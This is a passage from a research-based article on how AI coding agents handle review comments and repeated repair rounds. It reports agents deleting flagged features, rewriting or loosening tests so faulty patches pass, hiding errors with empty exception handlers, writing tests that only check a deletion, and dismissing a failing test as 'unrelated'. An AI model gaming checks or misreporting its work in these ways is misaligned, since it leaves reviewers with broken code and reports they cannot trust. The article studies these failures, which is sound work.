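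Wynter found these cases by inspecting the diffs. A test that tried to order a discontinued product would have caught the one in the shop. No one ran the projects' tests in the experiment, so some of the repairs that passed the build check may still be wrong. Wynter's reason for not running the tests is that most of the planted features were too small to have behaviour worth testing.

### When the findings are incomplete, or there are none

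Findings can also make an agent do worse. One Python pull request made a parameter of a shared function required but left four existing calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of Haiku's five runs with the deletion check on, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, CodeAssure reported nothing more, and the other three calls were still broken when the run ended.

Working alone, Haiku had repaired the same pull request all five times. It either corrected every call or gave the parameter a default value, which makes the old calls valid again. Sonnet and Fable chose the default value in every run, with or without findings. Pylint, a free linter for Python, had flagged all four calls, and CodeAssure Labs has since changed its checker to do the same. This is a single pull request, but Haiku treated the report it received as a complete list, and human reviewers often comment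 on the first instance of a repeated mistake and expect the author to find the rest.

The five correct pull requests had nothing to fix. Working alone, Haiku still made unnecessary changes in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable made them in 20 and removed a good feature in the other 5. In the 75 runs with findings and the deletion check on, CodeAssure reported nothing and no agent changed the code.

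The instructions may explain much of that contrast. Wynter told the agents working alone to review the change and fix its problems, and told the others to fix the findings, though there were none. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such wording matters a great deal. The researchers gave agents 200 bug reports for bugs that had already been fixed. When given only the bug report as instruction, five models made needless code changes in 35 to 65% of cases.

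Under that instruction, the model GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. The figure fell to 36.5% when the researchers told the model to edit the code, and rose to 88.5% when they told it to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if the bug was gone. The cautious wording also made agents more likely to leave an earlier fix alone when that fix was wrong or incomplete. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 81.3% of such cases, up from 70.7%. Wynter did not run the two workflows with the same instruction, so the clean pull requests do not show that the checker itself prevented the needless edits.

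### Comments from Copilot

Wynter also tried a more common source of comments, GitHub's Copilot code review in its default configuration. Haiku and Sonnet each ran three times on each of 24 defective pull requests, for 72 runs per model, and had one session per run to deal with the comments. Wynter left out the 25th defective pull request because Copilot repeatedly failed to review it.

Copilot's comments made little difference to the number of repairs. Haiku repaired the defect in 32% of runs and Sonnet in 46%, compared with 26% and 46% when they worked alone, counting only repairs that passed the build check. Wynter compared the scoring program's verdicts from before the build check and found no significant difference for either model. Haiku removed the feature in 13 of 72 runs (18%) and Sonnet in 9 of 72 (about 13%). Those rates are broadly similar to the rates with CodeAssure's findings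 and no deletion check, so agents' tendency to delete features does not depend on how one company phrases its reports. Copilot's comments on the correct pull requests led each model to make needless code changes in 12 of 15 runs.

CodeAssure's much higher repair rates of 69% and 90% come from an uneven comparison with Copilot. CodeAssure had each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that Wynter had planted violations of, and its agents could have a second session. Copilot had to infer the rules from the repository, though it could read the maintainers' own guides. Nine free analysis tools with no project-specific rules detected 8 of the 31 defects between them, while CodeAssure detected all 31. Wynter takes this to show that having a project's rules is valuable, not that one analyser is better, and the same caution applies to the comparison with Copilot. Copilot might do much better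 if a team wrote its rules into the custom instructions, but the study did not test that.

### How far to trust the numbers

Wynter discloses working for CodeAssure Labs, which develops the checker. The team behind the checker also wrote the scoring program. The checker and the scoring program agreed on whether the defects were gone in 94.8% of 748 runs, but tools built by the same team can share mistakes, and no outsider has audited the final diffs without knowing which set-up produced them. The outcome of every run is public, but the diffs, transcripts, scoring rules and exact instructions are available only under a confidentiality agreement. Anyone can therefore recompute the percentages, but checking whether a given run was really a removal requires the company's permission.

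The removal counts are more reliable than the repair rates, since checking whether a file is missing or empty takes little judgement. But they are a poor guide to how often agents remove flagged code in ordinary projects. Wynter's pull requests were small, and most of the defects that agents deleted were in brand-new files, which an agent can delete without breaking anything else. Agents have fewer chances to do this when a pull request edits existing code. All the models also came from one company and ran in one agent program, and other agents may behave differently.

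The agents could also delete files without approval, which is unusual. In an earlier study with the same checker, Wynter reported repair rates of 91 to 100% on 33 changes. Deleting a file in that study required approval, which nobody could give because the agents ran unattended. Wynter suggests that this explains part of the difference between the two studies but did not test it. If so, requiring permission to delete files might prevent many removals without any checker, but it would not stop an agent from deleting a validator within a file it keeps.

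### When deletion is the right answer

Deleting code is the right fix for some defects. In the 52 builds that Ginelli and colleagues examined, the developers had fixed six by removing code or undoing a change. One fix deleted a single assignment, and in another case the developers closed the pull request that had added a faulty method. Coding agents' merged performance fixes delete a larger share of lines than their rejected ones, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026).

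Agents also keep code they ought to delete. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) took 34 programming tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' fix, and added a check that fails if a particular piece of the old code remains. Of 136 attempts by four recent models, 63.2% passed the original tests, but only 41.9% also passed the new check. In a larger set of accepted patches from other models, 29% kept the code the developers had removed and put a condition or bypass around it. Ebrahimi and colleagues accept that keeping the old code can be a valid alternative, so not all of these patches were failures.

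Precise instructions only partly help. Ebrahimi and colleagues also built 200 tasks that required only deleting something from one file. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of them even when the instruction listed the exact lines to delete, mostly because it deleted too much or added code.

A reviewer can't judge a deletion from the deleted lines alone, because they don't show what the rest of the project still needs. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work this out. The researchers took code that 34 Python projects had deleted in the past, put it back into current versions so that it broke tests, and asked agents to clean it up. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully resolved 23% of the 200 tasks.

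Some agents left obsolete code in place, while others deleted code that was still in use. In the explainshell project, the model Kimi K3 removed a method that other code still called. It then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone, and that test passed. One of the project's existing tests failed because it called the missing method. Across all seven models, Yuan and colleagues counted 115 runs in which an agent broke a test file that had passed before. In 72 of those runs, the agent also repaired at least one failing test file, so a reviewer who checked only the previously failing tests would have seen progress.

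Searching the whole repository for callers would have settled the explainshell case. Callers are harder to find when they are in another company's program or when a configuration file names the function as text. A new feature, such as a command that users type themselves, may have no callers at all, and then only the task description shows that somebody wanted it.

If the code was wanted, the reviewer also has to find out whether something else now does its job. In the shop example, removing the validator from the schema is correct only if the service that creates orders runs the same check, and the deleted lines are the same either way. An agent that has moved the check can say where it went, and the reviewer can then open that file and try to order a discontinued product.

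## Edits that leave the defect in place

An agent can keep the flagged code, edit it, and still not repair it. Suppose the online shop has a function that applies discounts:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    return round(price * (1 - percent / 100), 2)
```

The reviewer comments that a discount above 100 makes the price negative and one below 0 raises it, and asks for an error in both cases. The agent's next revision can go wrong in at least five ways.

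### Five bad answers to one comment

A resubmission is the same code again. If a diff printed the whole function, it would show no plus or minus signs:

```diff
 def discounted(price, percent):
     return round(price * (1 - percent / 100), 2)
```

In this cosmetic change, the agent gives part of the formula a name, and the function returns the same result for every input:

```diff
-    return round(price * (1 - percent / 100), 2)
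+    factor = 1 - percent / 100
+    return round(price * factor, 2)
```

This partial fix stops discounts above 100, but a discount of -20 still turns a price of 50 into 60:

```diff
+    if percent > 100:
+        raise ValueError("discount must be between 0 and 100")
     return round(price * (1 - percent / 100), 2)
```

Haiku made a partial fix in Wynter's experiment when it corrected one broken call and left three others.

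The agent can also change something that the comment did not question. In the next revision it checks the price, which nobody had complained about, and a discount of 120 still produces a price of -10:

```diff
+    if price < 0:
+        raise ValueError("price must not be negative")
     return round(price * (1 - percent / 100), 2)
```

Finally, the agent can do what the reviewer asked and then go further, breaking code that worked:

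```diff
-    return round(price * (1 - percent / 100), 2)
+    if not 0 <= percent <= 100:
+        raise ValueError("discount must be between 0 and 100")
+    return int(price * (100 - percent)) / 100
```

The range check is right, but the new formula cuts off fractions of a cent instead of rounding them. An item at 12.49 with 15% off used to cost 10.62 and now costs 10.61. The concern is still present by Alenezi's definition, because the checks include ordinary prices.

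### Feedback friction

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described the problem early, using tests without any code. Five models answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing that answer. The model that had answered then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

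All the models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score they would have reached by using the feedback fully. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, even the best models stopped 15 to 25% short of that score. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options.

Jiang and colleagues looked at the questions that Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, never got right. Depending on the test, they attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to the model not acting on clear and accurate feedback. Another model classified the failures, and its labels agreed with human labels on a sample 96% of the time. The 100% figures include results on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so there were few failures to classify.

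Those models are now old, and later work has complicated the earlier findings in two ways. A model that improves after feedback may have benefited only from another try. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, measured this with thirteen open-weight models, on competitive programming problems among other tasks. Over ten attempts at the programming problems, average accuracy rose by 17.8 points with no feedback and by 35.1 points with feedback from the best teacher model available for each student, so about half of the larger gain needed no feedback. Which model received the feedback also mattered more than which model wrote it.

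Training can also improve a model's use of feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash used feedback better after reinforcement learning on teaching dialogues about mathematics. Model size seems to help as well. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the issues in naturalistic data with user feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it.

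*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest of these tests to code review. Agents received a bug report, a failed patch, and a review of the patch by a model that had seen the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a working patch in 67.9% of the Python tasks. The best scores in Java and C++ were 44.3% and 22.7%, both by DeepSeek-V3.1, though Claude often used up its $2 budget in those languages before producing a patch. Only working patches count towards the scores, so resubmitting the failed patch and nearly fixing the bug both count as zero.

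### What models change between attempts

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) examined the revisions themselves. The measure Seq@K is the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the share it solves in at least one of K independent attempts without feedback. The full study covers sixteen models and seven benchmarks, two of them in coding.

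In the coding tests, four models wrote short Python programs, with five attempts at each. The feedback included up to two failed tests, normally with the function call, the expected result and the actual result, and an instruction to fix the general logic and not hard-code those cases. Each new prompt contained all the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. For the main comparison, the researchers dropped 15 of the 100 tasks because the tests for those tasks called a function whose name was not in the instructions.

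The table shows the share of revised attempts that were identical to the previous attempt, averaged over both coding benchmarks. It also shows the success rates on the 40 tasks from one of those benchmarks, HumanEval Pro.

| Model | Identical resubmissions | Solved in five tries, no feedback | Solved in five tries, failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 35.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 25.0% | 89.2% |
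| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The four models look about equally good without feedback, but with it they are more than 50 points apart. Resubmitting unchanged code probably explains some of Qwen's low score, but DeepSeek rarely did this and still finished 40 points behind Sonnet, so most of its failed revisions contained some edit. The feedback also shows part of what the tests expect, and a reviewer's comment is seldom that explicit.

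In one task, Qwen and Sonnet each had to write a function that checks several bank accounts for a negative balance. It was one of the faulty tasks, so the required name, `any_account_below_zero`, appeared only in the feedback. Qwen called its function `below_zero` and submitted the same code three times. In its fourth attempt, it identified the mismatch, called it "a copy-paste error in the main problem header", and kept the wrong name. Its fifth attempt was identical to the first. Sonnet also started with a wrong name but corrected it on its second attempt and passed. Yen and colleagues chose the task because Sonnet recovered and Qwen did not, so it illustrates the behaviour but does not show how common it is.

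A program can count identical resubmissions, but the other revisions require judgment. Yen and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge them, after developing its instructions on 14 examples they had examined by hand and on 11 other tasks. They gave Opus the task, the feedback, both attempts and a diff, but did not tell it which model had written the attempts or whether they had passed. Opus listed every change the feedback requested and classified each as fully made, partly made or not made in the new attempt, quoting evidence.

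Of 842 revisions labelled by Claude Opus, 186 (22%) satisfied none of the outstanding requests, 289 (34%) satisfied some, and 367 (44%) satisfied all. Claude Sonnet independently labelled 165 revisions and agreed with Opus on 80%. No people labelled this set, and three of the models being tested were also Claude models. At most 274 of the 842 revisions came from coding tests, and the rest came from tests of instruction following and specialist knowledge. The 22% is therefore a poor estimate of how often coding agents ignore a review comment.

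Some of the clearest examples are in the tests without code. In one, GPT-5.2 was playing an adviser on side jobs and had been told to decline other subjects. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback on GPT-5.2's answer was that it should have declined. In each revision, it still argued about painting and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. It failed all five times for the same reason.

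Many revisions that satisfied every request still failed because they broke a requirement that had passed before. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast against 18 requirements. Its fourth attempt met all but one, which was to flag damaging generalisations about groups of people. The fifth attempt met that requirement but also proposed rewrites for material with serious ethical problems, which GPT-5.2 had been instructed not to fix. The third and fourth attempts had followed that rule.

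This kind of breakage was less common in the coding tests, perhaps because a short program has little else for a revision to break. A repository has far more code that a revision can break. In *TensorBench* (2026), which tested agents on tasks in a large programming framework, the share of failed attempts that broke at least one previously passing test ranged from 44.1% for Codex 5.3 to 65.4% for Gemini 3.1. In 19 of Codex 5.5's failures, all the tests the agent had written passed, but an existing test broke.

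The content of the feedback also mattered. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, models repaired 73.8% of the failed requirements when the critic knew the grading criteria and 36.8% when it did not, about the same as for independent retries with no feedback (36.5%). Some ineffective edits may therefore result from comments that don't identify the defect.

### Agents that get stuck

Coding agents also get feedback from the tests they run. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that feedback is repeatedly bad. They read the logs of three tools, OpenHands, Tools Claude and Agentless, on 150 reported issues from Python projects, each of which at least one of the tools had failed to resolve. All three tools ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that is now several generations out of date.

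Four annotators identified 342 failures and sorted them into 25 subcategories. In "non-progressive iteration", the agent repeatedly edits the same code, producing near-identical patches that differ in a variable name or the position of a condition. In "blind strategy switching", it drops its approach after a failed attempt and starts an unrelated one, which can leave fragments of incompatible fixes in different files.

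In "validation retreat", the agent weakens the test instead of correcting the code. It may comment out a failing check, loosen a condition, or change the test setup. In one issue from the web framework Django, an agent whose patch failed the tests rewrote the test script to "better match real Django usage". The new test suited the faulty patch, which still didn't meet the original requirement.

Liu and colleagues also describe "evasive repair", in which the agent hides the symptom. Another Django issue involved two database options that conflicted and caused an error. The agent wrapped the failing line like this:

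```python
try:
    qs = qs.only("pk")
except:
    pass
```

The program no longer stops with an error because it now ignores any error on that line, but the two options still conflict. A correct fix would have made them work together.

About half of the issues that OpenHands and Tools Claude failed (49.1% and 51.7%) involved a failure while the agent was testing and revising its patch. For OpenHands, these failures were more common on hard tasks (64%) than on easy ones (27%). The figures also include misread test results and broken test environments, so the repetitive patches, strategy switches and weakened tests account for only part of them.

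Liu and colleagues added a second agent that reviewed the first agent's plans and watched for stalled progress. Together, the two agents resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to resolve. In five of those 24, the earlier attempt had ended in an evasive repair. Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer model, resolved seven of the 108 working alone. For some of the 24, the fresh attempt may have helped more than the reviewer, since retries alone often help.

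Newer models seem to get stuck less often. According to *RepoLaunch* (2026), loops of failed edits made up 23.4% of failures in an early study of GPT-4 and less than 4% for the recent models it tested. The figures come from different sets of tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The program that runs the model also matters. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) combined three small open-weight models with six agent programs and classified 1,100 failed runs. The same model's main type of failure could differ between programs. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 of 100 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in AutoCodeRover. Liu and colleagues' results describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three tools, so other agents may get stuck in other ways or hardly at all.

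### Changes that go too far

Models also tend to change more than a repair requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small errors in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix. One function needed only a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and special handling of missing values. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version both passed all five tests.

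Zhu and colleagues also examined 530 of the largest unnecessary rewrites from five leading models. All passed their tests, but 34.7% changed the function's outputs or its effects on other data. Such changes can break callers that the tests don't cover. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess editing by about a third and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Agents also edit code that has no errors. Working alone on Wynter's correct pull requests, they changed 8 to 22 lines on average, depending on the model.

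The most direct evidence about review comments comes from *How AI code review can make correct code worse*, an April 2026 report by the AI company Imbue. Imbue had one Claude agent write code for tasks from two Python projects, a second program review it, and another Claude agent, the "fixer", deal with the comments. Imbue calls the fixer's changes "overreach" when they go beyond the review.

In one task, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how the web browser qutebrowser reads colours. The reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them, but it also rewrote the rounding, and an existing test began to fail. Sonnet noted the failure, called it "unrelated to our changes", and submitted the code.

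The review step made no statistically significant difference to the average test score. In more than 70% of trials the score did not change, although some of the edits fixed real problems that the tests did not cover. On one Ansible task, the original code passed 22 of 23 tests, and every fixer set-up reached 23 after the review. To check whether review made code worse, Imbue took 15 tasks on which the original code already passed every test. The reviewer commented on eight of them, mostly about missing tests. One of the 15 ended up worse, but a single case is too little to estimate how often this happens.

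Imbue then varied comment length in 64 trials on 16 tasks. The full comments contained more than 6,000 characters of explanation, and the summaries contained fewer than 1,000.

| Fixer and comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus, summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet, full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet, summary | 19 | 160 |

If the trials were evenly divided, each row covers 16 runs, so a single run can change the average substantially. Without the largest run in each row, Sonnet's averages would be about 26 lines with full comments and 10 with summaries. The difference remains, but it is based on very few runs, and a larger edit is not necessarily worse.

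The result was much worse on another Ansible task. The original code passed 16 of 17 tests, and the reviewer pointed out a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. With the summaries, Sonnet dealt with all three by changing four lines, and the score stayed at 16. With the full comments, it restructured eight files and changed 113 lines, and its code passed only 8 tests. Imbue thinks the longer analysis gave Sonnet enough material to devise its own approach and get it wrong.

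Softening the instructions also helped. Imbue originally told the fixer to fix the issues in the review, then tried several softer prompts, such as one that asked for a fix only when the agent was confident it was correct. All of them reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its worst regressions, but they had little effect on Opus. The softer wording works by letting the agent skip difficult comments, so a person still has to deal with those defects.

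## Defects and rejected approaches that come back

A repair that satisfied the reviewer in one round may not survive the next, because the agent goes on editing the same code. After a good repair, the shop's discount function looks like this:

```python
def discounted(price, percent):
    if not 0 <= percent <= 100:
        raise ValueError("discount must be between 0 and 100")
    return round(price * (1 - percent / 100), 2)
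```

In the next round, the reviewer asks for a single function that also gives members an extra 5% off. The agent writes a new one and leaves out the range check:

```diff
-def discounted(price, percent):
-    if not 0 <= percent <= 100:
-        raise ValueError("discount must be between 0 and 100")
+def final_price(price, percent, member=False):
+    if member:
+        percent += 5
     return round(price * (1 - percent / 100), 2)
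```

The new function does what the latest comment asked, but a discount of 120 produces a negative price again, which is a recurrence in Alenezi's sense.

A defect can also return because the agent must meet two requirements but meets only one at a time. The shop might require the checkout page to load for every basket. The error for bad discounts stops the page from loading, so the agent deletes the error. Negative prices come back, the reviewer objects, and the agent restores the error, which stops the page again. Each time, the agent answers the latest complaint with an approach that somebody has already rejected. The agent could meet both requirements by keeping the error and making the checkout page catch it and show a message.

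The same mistake can also appear in new code. A week later, in another pull request, the agent writes a function for gift vouchers that accepts any percentage. The earlier fix is still in place, but the agent has not applied the same correction to the new function.

### How often people undo reviewed changes

Human developers rarely undo a change they made for a reviewer. In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) read 2,401 review comments from 363 open-source Java projects. They randomly sampled 385 comments that asked for more understandable code, for example through a clearer name or better documentation. Developers accepted 323 of these suggestions, and the researchers followed the resulting changes through each project's history.

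No developer permanently reversed one of these changes within the same pull request. In seven cases, a commit undid the change and a later commit restored it. One developer removed a label marking some code as deprecated, put it back in the next commit, then removed it again.

Of the 314 changes that reached the main codebase, 260 were still there in the latest version. Developers removed 52 of the other 54 during ordinary maintenance, 42 by deleting the surrounding code or the whole file and ten by choosing a different solution. They reversed only two, less than 1% of the 314.

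This baseline probably makes people look better than they are, because it covers readability and not defects. People seldom have a reason to restore a bad name in a later edit, but a fix for a defect can fail when someone changes a helper in another file. People also respond superficially. In eight of the reviews, the developer claimed to have accepted the suggestion, once by replying "changed", but Oliveira and colleagues found no change in the code.

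### Repairs that break earlier work

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) measured how often a model's repairs break something that worked before. The study covers infrastructure-as-code, files that describe the servers, storage and permissions a company rents from a cloud provider. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote these files in the Terraform language for 458 requests. One program checked the syntax and another, Checkov, looked for security problems such as unencrypted storage. The model received the errors and tried again, up to five times.

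Agyekum and Santos studied 5,968 runs with different prompts and settings, which included 4,440 repair steps with Checkov results from both before and after. They counted a regression when one of 30 security checks passed before a step and failed after it.

The result depends heavily on the method of counting checks that apply to several things at once. For example, a file may define two encrypted storage areas, and a repair may leave one unencrypted. The inclusive count includes this as a regression, because the encryption check passed before and now fails for one area. The strict count excludes it, because the check still passes for the other.

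| Count | Runs with a regression | Repair steps with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 13.8% | 24.8% |
| Strict | 3.3% | 5.2% |

Agyekum and Santos defend the 3.3% figure and attribute most of the difference to how regressions were counted. But the strict count would miss a repair that removed encryption from nine of ten storage areas. The inclusive count errs the other way, recording a regression even when one storage area is encrypted, another is not, and the repair changes neither. The true rate lies somewhere between the two. For code review, the rates per step are more informative than the rates per run, because many runs had no two versions that Checkov could compare.

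Most regressions came with large rewrites. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps. In 79% of the steps with a regression (68% by the strict count), the model had added, removed or replaced whole blocks of the file, and security settings disappeared in the process. The shop's discount function lost its range check in the same way. A program sorted these causes, and nobody compared its labels with human judgement.

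The model repaired 36.6% of the regressions later in the same run, and 80.4% of those repairs came at the next step. By the strict count, it repaired 44%. On either count, more than half of the broken checks never passed again before the run ended.

Both models date from 2024, and each configuration ran only once per request. Newer models may rewrite less and keep more of what works. The feedback came from programs, which report every failure they detect, while a human reviewer may not notice that an old problem is back.

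### Access rules that flip back and forth

In 28.5% of the runs, at least one security check oscillated, meaning that it passed, failed and passed again, or the reverse. The Checkov checks that oscillated most often were CKV_AWS_356 (925 runs), CKV_AWS_111 (922) and CKV_AWS_109 (832). All three concern access control, the rules on what each person or program may do in an Amazon account. They cover things such as wildcard permissions, which grant access to everything, and the conditions attached to a permission.

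Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models cycled between policies that each satisfied some of the access rules. For instance, one version might limit which files a program can open but let it grant itself new permissions, and the next might do the opposite. After each attempt, the models received a list of failed checks, but not a list of the checks their previous version had passed. Agyekum and Santos propose, but have not tested, warning the model about newly broken checks and locking the settings that already pass.

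The counts are weaker evidence of cycling than they appear. The counting problem described above especially affects access rules, because they usually apply to several parts of a file. Access rules account for 38.5% of regressions by the inclusive count but only 9.2% by the strict one, where networking and encryption dominate.

The 28.5% oscillation rate is also hard to reconcile with the regression rates. A check that oscillates must go from pass to fail, which is a regression, yet the study has 1,698 runs with oscillation and only 823 with a regression, even by the inclusive count. The oscillation count may include versions with invalid syntax, which the regression count excludes. Until the difference is explained, 28.5% is best treated as an upper limit.

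### Why a static-analysis gate missed the damage

Requests unrelated to security can also weaken it over several rounds. In an experiment on 400 code samples, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) found that critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds of "improvements". This is growth in the number of vulnerabilities, so it can't be compared with the share of runs in which a check broke.

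In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) started with 24 small Python and Java programs that already had sensible defences, such as checks on user input. A model revised each program over ten rounds, in separate chains of requests for new features, more speed or better security, or of vaguely worded requests for improvement.

With GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The counts came from Semgrep, which checks code for dangerous patterns without running it. Requests for new features did the most harm, but 28.6% of the chains with requests for better security also got worse.

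Chen and colleagues then tested three more models, counting only vulnerabilities that Semgrep rated high or critical. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-4o figure also includes minor vulnerabilities, so these lower figures do not show that the three models are safer than GPT-4o.

Semgrep also misses the removal of defences, because it recognises dangerous code but not the absence of protective code. When asked to "simplify the code", a model deleted the function `validate_user_input`. When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with an empty block that discards every error. A request for an administrator shortcut produced code that bypassed the permission checks. Semgrep reported no new problem in any of these cases.

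Chen and colleagues measured this kind of hidden damage by having Claude Opus 4.5 review each program before and after the ten rounds. They also tried several gates, which are automatic checks that reject a revision and make the model try again. The table shows the share of GPT-5-Nano's chains that got worse by each measure.

| Gate | Serious Semgrep findings | Hidden security problems |
|---|---|---|
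| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| No new Semgrep findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests must pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and Semgrep together | 0% | 12.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' own gates | 0% | 2.1% |

The Semgrep gate eliminated the damage that Semgrep can detect, but hidden damage rose from 12 of 96 chains (12.5%) to 20 (20.8%), a difference that could be chance. The data offer little support for Chen and colleagues' explanation that the model may take a clean scan as a sign that the code is safe and then attempt larger rewrites. The model changed about 71,300 lines with the gate and 72,000 without it, and adding tests to the gate brought hidden damage back down to 12.5%. The Semgrep gate failed to prevent hidden damage, but the evidence that it caused more is weak.

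The researchers' system uses two checks in addition to the tests and the scan. One limits how many lines a revision may change. The other first lists the parts of the program that protect it, called anchors, and rejects a revision if an important anchor is missing. The system finds anchors by looking for functions whose names begin with prefixes such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, and for code between user input and a sensitive operation. When a revision fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. After too many failures, the system restores the last accepted version of the program.

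The anchors work on the same principle as the deletion check in Wynter's experiment. An agent may have a legitimate reason to move a defence, so the system lets it request a new location for an anchor if the code there gives the same protection.

With all the gates in place, the model completed only 77% of the requested changes, and refusing the rest may itself account for some of the improvement in security. The programs were single files of 25 to 392 lines. The hidden problems are based on one model's judgement, though the researchers confirmed the three examples by hand.

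### When each round builds on the last

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 26 programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 rounds of instructions. The agent keeps its code from one round to the next. Some instructions add a feature, some correct earlier behaviour, and others overturn an earlier decision. To continue after each round, the agent must pass tests for every requirement that still applies.

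In one 15-round task, the agent builds a tool that processes tables of data. In round 5, the user asks it to switch to a different kind of checksum (a short code that reveals whether a file has changed). In round 10, the user asks it to rename the field that stores the checksums. An agent that still uses the old field name in round 11 has kept an approach the user explicitly rejected.

Shen and colleagues ran 13 models in the same agent program. For comparison, they also had each model do each round separately, starting from a correct solution to all the earlier rounds.

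| Model | Single rounds passed | Score when building on its own code | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 36.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 46.7% | 13.7% | 11.5% |

Twelve of the 13 models scored 22 to 40 points lower on continuous work than on single rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on single rounds but third when it had to build on its own code. The scoring favored continuous work in one respect, since it counted the best of four attempts, while each single round allowed only one.

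However, the scoring rule causes part of the gap. A model that fails round 3 gets no credit for any later round, even if it could have passed them. A model with an independent 75% chance of passing each of nine rounds would score about 65% with four attempts, even if its earlier code caused no problems in later rounds. Models tend to fail the same hard round repeatedly, so the rule could account for more of the gap.

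Shen and colleagues report that models could solve 57% of the failed rounds when they started from correct code. This seems to show that the models' own earlier code was holding them back, but the figure appears to include rounds they never reached, since the number of failures rises from 886 in round 1 to 2,931 in round 7 even though fewer runs were still going by then. The share that passed, counting the best attempt, fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 22.8% in round 4 and 21.3% in round 5, so most of the models still going after round 4 also passed round 5.

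The reasons for failure are more informative about recurrence. A language model labelled each failed round, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Regressions, in which an edit broke earlier behaviour, made up 2.4% of failures in rounds that only added features and 11.2% in rounds that corrected earlier behaviour. In rounds that overturned an earlier decision, 6.4% of failures were regressions, and in another 14.9% the code still followed the old decision. Asking an agent to revise its work seems riskier than asking it to add to it.

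Regressions made up a larger share of failures for the strongest models, at 18.2% in later rounds. Shen and colleagues accept that selection explains part of this pattern, because weaker models often failed before there was much to break. Among the weakest models, 57.4% of failed runs ended in the first fifth of the task, compared with 14.4% among the strongest. The larger share of regressions therefore does not mean that stronger models are more careless with finished work. The numbers are also small, with regressions making up 35% of the strongest models' 17 failures in round 2. In every group, the most common failure by far was missing a requirement that still applied.

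### How many rounds help

Most of the benefit of repeated repair comes in the first three or four attempts. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing repair tools and a simple chat-style loop with three low-cost models. After each failed attempt, the model received the errors and tried again, up to ten times. The table shows how much each repair increased the number of completed tasks over the previous step, averaged over the models.

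| Task and tool | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, chat-style loop | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Writing tests, CASCADE | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Writing code, INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Translating code, LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The percentages for the chat-style loop are large because its starting point was low. For a given tool, the gains shrank at a similar rate whichever model it used, so the design of the feedback may matter more than the model. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat the runs for every combination. Stronger models may also need fewer attempts.

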